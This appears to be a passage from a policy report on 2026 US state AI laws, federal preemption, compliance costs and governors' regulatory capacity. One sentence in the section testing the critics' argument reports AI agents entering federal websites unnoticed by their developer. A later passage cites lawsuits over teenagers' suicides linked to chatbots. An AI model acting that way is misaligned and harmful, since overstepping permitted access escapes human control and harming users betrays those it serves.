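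If the warehouse ignores him, he cannot sue under the new law, which only the attorney general can enforce, though he may still be able to sue under existing discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct any fixable violation. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the ban on private suits and the exemptions for many industries likely to use this software.

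California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply only when software substantially replaces a human decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a company avoids them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. A recruiter who reads all 200 applications and uses the software's ranking as one consideration would meet that test. Colorado's law would still apply if the ranking affected the outcome more than trivially. California's test comes close to defining genuine human control, but an inspector would have to watch the recruiter at work to know whether she met it.

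Enforcement of Colorado's law may be delayed. The state agreed to pause enforcement in xAI's lawsuit, and the legal news site LawFuel reports that the pause also covers the replacement law. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) explains that xAI will not ask the court to block the law until 28 days after the attorney general finishes the rules, and that the pause ends 14 days after the court decides that request. If the final rules appeared on 15 December, xAI would file on 12 January, so the pause would last at least until late January and probably much longer. Accounts differ on whether the pause protects only xAI or every company.

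Companies want more time to comply. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind later decisions. The objection is fair because Weiser leaves office in January and a successor could take a stricter view.

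### Monitoring and other rights at work

Employees have fewer protections against monitoring. Since 2022, New York State has required private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, telephone calls or internet use. The attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first violation. The law does not give employees a right to refuse, and an employer that has given notice can have software score every call. Illinois gives workers more power over their biometric data. A 2008 law requires employers to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and workers can sue employers that don't.

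Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have imposed a similar requirement nationally. Officials will learn only what employers tell them, and an employer may not know whether a job disappeared because of AI or because sales fell.

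Retraining workers is different from giving them legal rights. If a call centre started using software to score its staff and a year later replaced half of them with a chatbot, retraining would help the people who lost their jobs. Legal rights could have let staff see their scores and challenge a wrong one before it led to a dismissal. Retraining requires nothing of employers, which probably makes it easier for governors of both parties to support.

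Unions have asked states for legal rights. At a press conference in Sacramento, state labour leaders and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, called for safeguards against AI that threatens workers' jobs, rights and freedoms. The state leaders included the president of the federation's North Carolina branch.

### The association's work on jobs

The National Governors Association has concentrated on training. In January 2026 it set up a working group with the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit, and the consulting firm McKinsey. Advisers to governors from more than 20 states have met every two months since, according to the association's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026).

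The advisers' main task was to write *A Roadmap for Governors on AI & the Future of Work*. The National Governors Association planned four parts: a description of the technology and its likely effects on jobs, a survey of state and federal policy, options for governors, and ideas for reorganising the state workforce around AI. It was due in November, but there was no public sign of it by early December, though governors may have received it privately. The policy options would be worth reading first, because they could show whether the advisers considered rights at work as well as training.

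The $1 million partnership with RAISE US has the narrower purpose of finding ways for states to encourage companies to retrain and redeploy staff, support people between jobs, and design training around employers' needs, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*. Governors will hear the findings at their winter meeting in Washington on 18–20 February 2027. RAISE US already works with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah on apprenticeships and short courses, so two of the Council's four states will provide some of the experience the others learn from.

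Retraining has been evaluated for longer than any AI law, with mixed results. A large randomised study for the US Labor Department found that giving jobseekers access to federally funded training, on top of help from advisers, did not raise their earnings over the next 30 months. Programmes that trained people for particular industries with vacancies nearby did better in several other trials. The partnership's interest in employers' needs is therefore sensible, but AI may change those needs before a trainee finishes the course.

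### The four governors' records

The table sets one or more measures from each state beside the governors' wish to protect residents.

| State | Measure | What it does | Who enforces it | Present governor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Protection From Predatory Pricing Act | Restricts grocers' use of personal data to raise prices for individuals | State regulators | Moore proposed and signed it |
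| Indiana | House Enrolled Act 1408 | Requires parental consent for social media accounts under 16 and restricts algorithmic recommendations | Attorney general | Braun signed it |
| North Carolina | Session Law 2024-37 | Extends criminal penalties to AI-made intimate images | Police and prosecutors | None; it predates Stein |
| North Carolina | Executive Order 24 | Sets up a framework for AI in state government | State administration | Stein issued it in September 2025 |
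| Utah | Mental-health chatbot law | Requires disclosure and limits the use of personal data | Division of Consumer Protection | Cox signed it |

Cox has the longest record. AI Law Wiki counts nine AI-related bills that he signed in April 2026 alone, while ungovr counts four new AI laws from that year's session, including one on disclosing health insurers' use of AI in deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. The counts presumably differ because the two sources have different standards for how much a bill must concern AI to be included. Moore has signed a consumer law that no other state had tried, but Maryland's bills to make chatbots identify themselves died in April. None of the measures in the table gives employees a say over their employer's software, although Moore promised workers a voice when the principles came out.

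A governor's record also depends on the legislature. Stein could issue an executive order for state agencies on his own authority, but he could not use one to impose rules on private companies. Several bills that would have imposed such rules were still in committee in Raleigh in mid-2026. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026) sets out a licensing scheme for chatbots, and a broader bill included bias audits for employers' software. Even if Congress preserved every state power the governors ask for, the legislature would still have to use those powers to protect North Carolina's workers.

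## Does a patchwork of state laws hold AI back?

State AI laws differ, and a company that sells across the country has to comply with all of them. Critics of state authority argue that the cost of compliance, which small companies can least afford, makes American companies build and sell AI more slowly than they could and lets China gain ground. They conclude that Congress should replace the states' rules with one national rule.

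The White House makes every step of this argument. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said in early 2026 that states were going in "fifty different directions". *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) quotes that remark and disputes it. Industry groups side with Sacks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, complained on 1 December of increasingly fragmented requirements (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). Crenshaw and Richards (2025) make the same case on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, and Engine makes it on behalf of start-ups. Some free-market think tanks agree, and the Free State Foundation (2026) points to the very wide range of targets and approaches in state bills. Hayden wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which is also conservative, so this is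 partly a dispute within the right.

### How much state laws differ

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice the 634 of the year before. Legislatures enacted 144 of them, but supporters of preemption usually quote the number of bills. Many of the enacted laws require nothing of private companies. Some fund university courses, for example, or set rules for how a state agency uses software. Hayden, using a slightly earlier count, reports that 26 of the year's new laws directly regulated AI companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which left out criminal statutes and bills that mention AI only in passing, found 210 bills that could affect private developers and deployers, 20 of which had passed.

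Even the lists of state AI bills are unreliable. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, judged that roughly 40% of the supposed thousand bills were not really about AI. He doubted that more than about 40 proposals a year mattered to the development of frontier models. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* reports that nearly 400 of the 1,500 bills in a widely used database had nothing to do with AI.

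These corrections weaken the slogan more than the argument. One strict law in California can cost a company more than fifty study commissions do, and companies have to track bills before anyone knows whether they will pass. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites counts showing that bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. The pace has since slowed, at least for enacted laws. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states had passed 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025.

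It matters more whether the laws that do bind companies are similar. Those for frontier models largely are, because New York and Illinois followed California's template. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills earlier, endorsed the Illinois one and called the process a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for everyone. A developer would be unlikely to endorse that if state laws were seriously slowing it down.

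Chatbots are a better example for the critics. Brennen counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots and similar products in the first half of 2026, six in Democratic-controlled states and eight in Republican-controlled ones. Most build on the California and New York laws of 2025. They differ on whether companies must verify ages and involve parents, requirements that Republican legislators favour more strongly. Engine lists bigger differences. Oregon lets individuals sue, Georgia covers chatbots embedded in other products, and Tennessee has made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. A company that trained one model for the whole country could not comply with Tennessee's law by adding a warning for users there.

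Critics of the patchwork of state laws are mostly wrong about frontier safety. They are right about chatbots, although most states had passed no law on companion chatbots by mid-2026.

### One product in three states

Suppose a start-up with $2 million in annual revenue sells a homework chatbot in three states. The figures here are invented to illustrate the kinds of costs it might face. Each law that differs from the others costs the company $10,000 in legal advice and $30,000 to build and test a version that complies. A yearly report to each government costs $2,000. The company could instead build a single version that satisfies all three laws, for $40,000.

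| Rules | Legal advice | Building and testing | Reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different laws, three versions | $30,000 | $90,000 | $6,000 | $126,000 |
| Three different laws, one version | $30,000 | $40,000 | $6,000 | $76,000 |
| Three matching laws | $10,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | $46,000 |
| One federal law | $10,000 | $30,000 | $2,000 | $42,000 |

A single version works when one state's rule goes further than another's. If one state requires a reminder every hour and another every three hours, the company can show everyone the hourly one. A single version works badly for age checks, because asking every user for identification would lose the company customers in the two states that don't require it. The table doesn't include that loss.

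Most of the saving comes from making the laws match, which either Congress or the states could do. Replacing three different state laws with matching ones saves the company $80,000, and replacing those with a federal law saves another $4,000. But the advantage of a federal law grows with the number of states. If all 50 had the same law, the company would spend $100,000 on reports alone unless the states accepted a shared one.

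A national rule could also be expensive. If the federal law required a $100,000 outside audit, the company would pay $142,000, more than it would under three different state laws. Companies that ask for a single rule usually want a light one, and published estimates of what state laws cost seldom separate the cost of differing laws from the cost of strict requirements.

### What the cost estimates rest on

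Crenshaw and Richards have the most quoted figures, a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of economic output by 2030. They started from a study by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank, which projected that the state would lose 40,000 jobs because of its 2024 AI law. They then used an economic model to apply the same requirements to the whole country. Because every state would then have the same law, the figures estimate the effect of one strict rule, which Congress could also pass, rather than the effect of a patchwork. The Common Sense Institute mostly left out effects on consumers, so the figures also omit any benefit to the people the law was meant to protect.

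The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, estimates that stringent AI rules could cost Florida $38 billion a year. The estimate covers rules made inside the state, outside it or both, so it also combines the effect of strict rules with the effect of rules that differ between states.

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) went much further. CCIA took a forecast that AI would raise the country's output by 1.5% by 2035, calculated the extra federal tax, and credited all $561 billion of it to preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy without preemption. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the figure would be $56 billion. The remaining $39 billion of the $600 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA assumed, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would raise contractors' use of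 AI by 20%, and multiplied this by a 15% gain in productivity to get a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion in contracts.

ACT | The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, cites a finding that compliance makes up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The figure comes from an EU-funded study, so it doesn't measure what American companies spend because state laws differ.

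California's own estimates have a firmer basis, because the state had economists assess the cost of particular rules before it adopted them. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* treats those estimates as a lower bound for what similar rules might cost elsewhere. Crenshaw and Richards put the burden on a small business in California at nearly $16,000 a year, though this includes new privacy and cybersecurity duties. They also imagine such costs deterring a local coffee shop from expanding into other states. California's privacy act generally applies to companies with revenue above about $26 million or with data on at least 100,000 Californians, so the coffee shop would probably be exempt.

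None of these studies isolates the cost of differences between state laws. A researcher could do so by asking a sample of companies what they spend complying with existing state laws and what they would save if those laws had identical terms. The differences plausibly raise costs, and the worked example suggests how, but without such a survey nobody knows whether the total is large.

### Small companies and the race with China

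The claim about small companies is the soundest part of the argument, because legal advice costs roughly the same whatever a company's size. Three versions of the homework chatbot would cost the start-up 6.3% of its revenue, but would cost a company with $2 billion in revenue about 0.006%. Governors have accepted the point before. When Glenn Youngkin, then the Republican governor of Virginia, vetoed a broad AI bill in 2025, he objected to its burden on "smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments" (quoted by the James Madison Institute).

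In a Chamber of Commerce poll, 65% of small businesses were concerned about the costs of differing state laws, up 14 points from 2024, according to CIO Dive. Crenshaw and Richards add that a third would scale down their use of AI under rules like those in Colorado and California. These answers are predictions about laws that many respondents may never have to follow. The frontier laws, for instance, place their heaviest duties on only the largest developers, though Engine replies that a standard for the largest models also affects the start-ups that build on them.

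The claim about China has the least support. A typical version, published in Lawfare, says that a patchwork of costly state rules will undermine America's ability to compete with China unless Congress preempts them. Supporters of this claim have not shown that any state law delayed an American model or helped a Chinese one. In 2026, the clearest case of a government keeping an American frontier model off the market involved the federal government, when the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

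The claim also fits badly with the one about small companies. The developers that compete with China's best laboratories spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and publishing a safety plan in three states costs very little by comparison. The companies that suffer most from differing laws sell homework chatbots and hiring software, and few of them compete with those laboratories. Critics could answer that a country also competes by using AI widely, so delays in ordinary products add up. That would be a reason to make chatbot and hiring rules more alike, but it gives little support to overriding state laws on frontier safety, which already resemble one another.

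### What the Constitution forbids

If state laws obstructed national trade, a company might ask a court to stop them without waiting for Congress. Judges have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not obstruct that commerce, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bars protectionism. If Indiana required companies to audit hiring software only when it came from another state, a court would almost certainly strike the law down.

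Courts are much more likely to uphold a law that treats local and outside companies alike. Under a test from 1970, they uphold such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how much this test protects companies. Californians had voted in 2018 to ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in cages too small to turn around in. Since most farms that supply California are outside the state, the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farmers in Iowa.

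All nine justices rejected a rule that a state law is invalid because its practical effects fall mostly outside the state. They split on the balancing test, with five voting to dismiss the producers' claim and four voting to let it continue. Some of the five thought judges cannot weigh a company's costs against voters' moral concerns, and others thought the producers had not described a large enough burden on trade between states. The test therefore survives, but companies will find it hard to win with it.

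An AI developer might do somewhat better in court than the farmers did. A pork producer can keep a separate herd for California, but a developer would find it expensive to train a separate model for Tennessee, so a law that dictates training is more vulnerable to challenge than one that requires an on-screen reminder. But a judge may more readily accept a state's interest in preventing injuries to its own children than its interest in the welfare of pigs in Iowa. Courts also rule on one law at a time, so a developer that defeated Tennessee's felony provision would still face 13 other chatbot laws that differ from one another. In practice, only Congress or the states themselves can make the rules uniform.

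### Trying rules out and agreeing on them

Supporters of state authority reply that Congress will write a better law if states have tried several first. The idea is usually put in the terms Justice Louis Brandeis used in 1932, when he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the claim about risk, arguing that a state's experiment with a digital product can disrupt business beyond its borders.

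Colorado is the best test so far. It delayed its 2024 law on discrimination by algorithms after companies objected, then replaced it with a narrower one. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Brennen describes the near-total collapse of such laws in 2026. The Chamber's figures are estimates of what the country would have lost if Congress had adopted Colorado's first law nationwide, so anyone who believes them should find this retreat reassuring. Because that first law never took effect, legislators learned how companies react to such duties but not whether the duties reduce discrimination.

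Uniformity can also come from the states. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, drafts model statutes for legislatures to adopt. Its Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales and loans, was published in 1952 and took about fifteen years to reach nearly every state, which would be too slow for AI. States can move faster by copying one another's laws, as the three frontier laws show, but then whichever large state acts first chooses the text, and later states can still add to it.

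States can make a firmer agreement through an interstate compact, a contract that binds every state that joins. More than 40 states use one to recognise each other's nursing licences. A compact on AI could let a company file one report with a shared office, which would remove most of the extra cost of complying with 50 matching laws. Each joining state's legislature would have to pass it, and the states would need Congress's consent if it increased their power by reducing the federal government's.

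The remaining reply is that a weak national rule can cost more than several good state rules once harm is included. Suppose the three different laws on homework chatbots cost the start-up $126,000 and prevent injuries that would have cost families $500,000. A federal rule costs it $42,000 but prevents only $100,000 of harm. The state laws leave the country $374,000 better off, and the federal rule $58,000. If the state laws prevented only $150,000 of harm, the federal rule would be better. The state laws have to prevent at least $84,000 more harm than the federal rule to justify their extra cost. The industry estimates cannot show which case is closer to the truth because they include only what companies pay, not what residents gain.

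### How far the governors' principles answer the objection

The National Governors Association wants the principles to make state rules more consistent. Judging by the figures for the homework chatbot, matching state laws would achieve most of what the critics want without preemption. However, the governors have not proposed a model statute, compact or shared report.

A governor can make state laws more consistent by bargaining over a signature, as happened in New York. As Hayden describes it, the RAISE Act that the legislature passed barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's law has no such ban, and New York apparently dropped its own to match. The change gave companies a common template but removed a protection for New Yorkers. If every governor treated consistency as the main aim, the first large state to act would in effect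 limit how strict the other states' laws could be.

The request that safeguards match credible, evidence-based risks could help with the most extreme state laws. The evidence that chatbots endanger children is serious but incomplete. Hayden cites lawsuits over the suicides of two teenagers, aged 14 and 16, and reports that three in four teenagers have used chatbots. This evidence supports crisis procedures and limits on how chatbots treat minors, but it is a much weaker argument for making it a felony to train a model that offers anyone emotional support. A governor who applied the standard strictly would have a reason to veto such a bill. Removing a few extreme laws would help companies more than removing dozens of ordinary ones.

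Legislators who accept the same evidence can still disagree about how much privacy to give up for age checks. The standard also conflicts with the wish for consistency. Researchers can compare what happens to children in states that require age checks and in states that require only reminders. They lose that comparison if every state adopts the same rule at once, and the regular reviews the governors want will have less evidence to use. It would also be fair to apply the standard to preemption. Congress would then ask for credible evidence that differences between state laws do serious damage, and the estimates published so far would not provide it.

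The governors' wish to protect small companies could make the patchwork worse. States usually protect these companies with exemptions, and each state can choose a different one. A start-up with 40 employees might be exempt in a state that counts employees, covered in one that counts users, and unsure whether it is covered in a third that considers what its model can do. It would have to pay a lawyer in each state to find out whether the law applied to it.

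States could remove much of this cost without giving up their power to be strict. The Future of Privacy Forum found that states still define artificial intelligence, chatbots and frontier models differently. Legislatures could agree on common definitions, size thresholds and reporting forms while each still decided what companies must do. A state that wanted hourly reminders could still require them, and the start-up with the homework chatbot would have to work out only once whether it had made a companion chatbot.

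## Do governors understand AI well enough to regulate it?

Each state government would still need someone who knows enough about AI to write common definitions and reporting forms. On 23 November, the day after the principles came out, Charles complained in Townhall that governors had admitted they don't understand AI but were demanding a say in regulating it.

### What the governors conceded

The supposed admission comes from an interview the Council's four leaders gave to Bloomberg This Weekend. Charles supports it with a post on X by Ahmad Shah Mohibi, who wrote that the four "do not think government understands AI well enough to regulate it". Mohibi was paraphrasing and did not quote Moore, Braun, Stein or Cox. The appeal to Congress over preemption that Stanciuc reports came from the same interview.

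If all four agreed on the point, they were probably answering an interviewer's question, and the phrase "well enough to regulate it" may have been the interviewer's.

The claim also changed as it spread. Mohibi wrote about "government", which includes Congress and federal agencies, while Charles's headline is about governors. Mohibi also wrote later in the post that officials "do not yet fully understand" AI, which is a much weaker claim than that they don't understand it well enough to regulate it.

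Cox had made a smaller concession in a September interview, listed in CBS News' *Utah governor on AI, mail-in ballots, gas prices and national debt* (2026). According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Губернатор Юти Кокс закликав Конгрес США активніше обговорювати ризики ШІ* (2026), he acknowledged that government does not always respond well to new technology but insisted that it take part in the discussion. Officials who cannot judge a danger themselves can still notice that specialists are alarmed, and Cox said that the people who know most about AI are also the most worried, though he did not support halting its development.

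### Testing the argument

Set out in steps, the criticism is:

1. Governors do not understand AI well enough to regulate it.
2. Officials should not regulate what they do not understand well enough.
3. So governors should not regulate AI.

The second step is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on the first, and the paraphrase of the interview is weak evidence for that. If the governors conceded only that they don't fully understand AI, the first step is easy to accept, but the second is false. Pharmacists sold aspirin for about seventy years before scientists worked out how it relieves pain, and states licensed the pharmacists throughout. AI developers don't fully understand their models either, and OpenAI did not at first notice that its agents had entered federal websites.

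The concession, as Mohibi reported it, also counts against Congress. The White House framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to evaluate advanced AI, which suggests that not everyone is confident they have it. The sponsors of the June House draft also wanted a much larger budget for the federal centre that evaluates models. A historical study from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has sometimes preempted state law to draw on federal expertise, especially on national security, but that reason is weaker if the federal government lacks the expertise.

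Congress would need some knowledge of AI even to stop states from regulating it. A law that preempts state chatbot rules rests on a judgement that those rules do more harm than good, and a legislator who knows too little to write such a rule may also know too little to judge its effects.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, came close in September to saying that no government should regulate AI yet. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". Companies know more about AI than any legislature, but they also profit from releasing a model early, and their knowledge does not remove that incentive. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* argues for ensuring that AI laboratories make decisions in the public interest.

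Charles has a stronger case if the point is that ignorance produces bad laws. The legislators behind Tennessee's felony for knowingly training AI to offer emotional support seem to have had a real harm in mind but a poor idea of how companies build chatbots. Ned Lamont, the Democratic governor of Connecticut, expressed the same worry before most of these laws existed. In Bloomberg Law's *Democratic Governors Seek AI Middle Path Policy Under Trump* (2025), he was unimpressed by calls to do something, "because the question is, what do you want to do?" By October 2026, Connecticut had at least one modest answer, a rule requiring employers to say in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved. Officials can enforce that rule with very little knowledge of AI.

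### What an official has to know

The knowledge a regulator needs depends on the rule.

| Rule | What an official must find out | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot must tell users that it is software | Whether the message appeared | Any inspector |
| Hiring software must not put women at an unjustified disadvantage | How men and women fared, and whether the job explains the difference | An employment agency with a statistician |
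| A developer must report stolen model weights within 72 hours | Whether a theft happened, and when the company knew | Investigators with access to records and staff |
| A developer must follow an adequate safety plan | Whether the company's tests support its claims | Specialist auditors |
| A developer may not release a model that could help make a weapon | What the model can do, and what the tests may have missed | A small number of specialists |

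The first two rules concern the use of AI, which the governors want to keep under state authority. Suppose an employer's software recommends 30 of 100 male applicants for interviews and 18 of 100 equally qualified women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% threshold that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a warning sign of discrimination. An investigator can calculate this without knowing anything about the software, although finding the cause may require an expert.

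Much of this work is already under way. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes attorneys general using consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws against AI products. These cases depend mostly on questions that state lawyers have long handled, such as what an advertisement promised or whether a company shared data it had agreed to keep private.

The doubt about governors is justified, however, for the last two rules in the table. A state official who received a favourable report on a frontier model could not easily tell whether the testing was thorough or superficial. The principles partly allow for this by making the federal government responsible for the national risks of AI development and by asking for independent reviewers. A governor could therefore accept that states know too little to judge a frontier model and still defend most of the division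 of roles. It would be harder to defend a state that set its own limits on models' dangerous abilities.

### How states regulate medicine, insurance and electricity

Governors and legislators don't need to understand surgery or insurance pricing for their states to regulate them. Legislatures set general duties and leave the technical decisions to agencies that employ specialists. If a patient complains that a surgeon was careless, for example, a state medical board made up largely of doctors can examine the records and suspend the surgeon's licence.

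State insurance departments employ actuaries, who calculate risks, and examiners, who can demand to see a company's books. They also draft rules together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Under a model bulletin the commissioners adopted in 2023, insurers should keep a written programme for managing their AI systems and expect regulators to ask for evidence of it. Many states have since issued a version of the bulletin. This is a working example of the shared approach the governors want, in a field where regulators already had such staff.

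A regulator can obtain knowledge it lacks by requiring companies to provide it, as public utility commissions do. An electricity company that wants to raise its prices has to file evidence of its costs. The commission's engineers and accountants question that evidence, and lawyers for consumers often can too. The commission can refuse the increase if the company fails to prove that it needs the money. A state could similarly require an AI company to show that its product is safe enough for a particular use. Officials would still have to assess the evidence, but they would not have to produce it.

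The comparison has limits. Medical boards apply standards that doctors developed over generations, but there is no agreed standard for training a frontier model carefully. An electricity company cannot move its power lines out of the state, while an AI developer may have no office there. These agencies also took decades to build, and AI changes faster than surgery or power lines do.

Expert agencies can also become too close to the industries they regulate, since both recruit from the same small group of people. Governors' advisers already face a mild version of this problem. According to the National Governors Association's *AI and the Future of Work Roundtable*, they heard from Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. Malachowsky surely knows the technology, but Nvidia makes more money if AI spreads quickly. The session was about jobs, and states compared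 ideas such as live data on which occupations AI may affect. It may have helped governors plan training programmes, but they would not have learned from it how to read a safety audit.

### State staff and budgets

States' capacity to oversee AI is small and uneven. A November survey by NASCIO, reported in StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), found that states are quickly creating senior AI posts, but many of the people in them lack staff, funding or authority. Doug Robinson, NASCIO's director, had said in January that "the technical capacity and workforce skills are very thin", according to Route Fifty.

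Robinson was talking about state governments' own use of AI, not their regulation of companies. A state with a poor chatbot can still have a capable attorney general. The weakness still matters, because a legislature that wants technical advice on a bill will often ask the same few people who work on the state's own AI. Using AI can also teach officials about its faults. Indiana, for example, runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions from the state's entire website, and staff who check its answers will learn how such systems go wrong.

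New York has done the most to hire regulators. DIGIT can draw on the rest of its department's experience supervising banks and insurers, but it has only just begun to hire. The attorney general's separate unit will also investigate possible harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

There appears to be no public total for what the 50 states spend on regulating AI. New York's centre at Binghamton University has $55 million, which would be $11 million a year if spread over five years. The federal centre has roughly $15 million a year, so the largest states may be able to compete with the federal government's present effort, but most others could not. If each state hired ten specialists at an assumed $300,000 a year, the 500 specialists would cost $150 million a year, and the states would be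 competing for them with one another and with the AI companies. A shared team of 50 would cost $15 million a year.

NASCIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that states need time, money and expertise to use AI well, and calls for federal resources and training. NASCIO's members don't treat this shortage as a reason to give up state authority, since Robinson wants a federal floor that states can build on. The two positions are compatible, but states that ask for both authority and training should expect Congress to ask how long the training will take.

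### Few direct replies

Townhall's article seems to be the only substantial criticism of the principles published by early December. Direct responses from AI companies, safety groups, unions or members of Congress are hard to find. Obernolte spoke on the day the principles came out, but about the prospects of federal legislation. According to Charles, he said that major parts of the package had passed the relevant House committees and were waiting for a vote by the full House.

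CCIA argued for a single set of rules a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This was part of a longer campaign in which the industry had already lost in the Senate and in Connecticut. Other objections to the governors' text must therefore come mostly from what people have said about AI policy and the governors themselves.

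### Too general to guide a bill

A principle gives useful guidance if it would lead someone drafting a bill to change the text. The requests for independent safety reviews and incident reports do this, because a drafter can easily see whether a bill requires them. Most of the document is more like the wish for both innovation and safety, which almost any sponsor could claim to have satisfied already.

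The Council's short life and need for agreement between the parties explain why the text is vague, but they do not make it more useful. The objection about vagueness is more serious than Charles's because it would remain even if every governor were an expert. The governors could answer the objection at their winter meeting in February by publishing model wording for one disputed clause, such as a savings clause for laws that protect children.

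### Presidential ambitions

Curi calls Moore a potential 2028 presidential candidate and reports that Moore expects AI to be a major subject of the race. Moore also connects AI with a wider Democratic message about corruption and money in politics. Curi names Newsom, Hochul, Cox and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, among the others who present themselves as filling the gap left by Washington.

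Some of the evidence points the other way. Moore issued his first order on AI in January 2024, when a Democrat was president and blaming the White House would have gained him nothing. Cox was one of 17 Republican governors who asked Congress in June 2025 to drop the ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). The ban was part of Trump's main budget bill, so opposing it was not an obvious way to win favour in the party. Braun did not sign that letter, but his immediate ambition was more local. He was expected to announce his campaign for a second term six days before the principles appeared, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Gov. Braun maintains data center support ahead of reelection announcement* (2026).

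Ambition for higher office doesn't make a governor's proposal wrong, and it gives the governor a reason to produce one that works. But Moore's ambition could still break up the Council. If he uses AI to attack Trump and Republicans in Congress during 2027, Braun and Cox will find it harder to work with him. His interview with Axios, three days after publication, was already more partisan than anything in the text.

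### Too little or too much from developers

Cox has supplied the best evidence that the governors ask for too little. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that in September he called for mandatory safety reports and protection for employees who expose dangers. The Council's specific requests cover incident reports but not whistleblowers. The omission matters more because states have few specialists. An office with a handful of staff is unlikely to discover a theft of model weights that a company has hidden, but an engineer at the company may know about it. Protecting that engineer from dismissal would cost a state much less than hiring investigators, and it should be easier for Republicans and Democrats to accept than fines or a power to shut models down.

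People who share Johnson's view that companies can restrain themselves would make the opposite complaint, that the governors ask for too much. The largest developers have weakened that complaint by promising the White House that they would hire outside auditors. They could still object to penalties for failing to do so, or to sending incident reports to state offices with too few staff to understand them. Congress could address the staffing objection by having a federal agency with technical staff receive the full reports and send states the warnings they need to act on.
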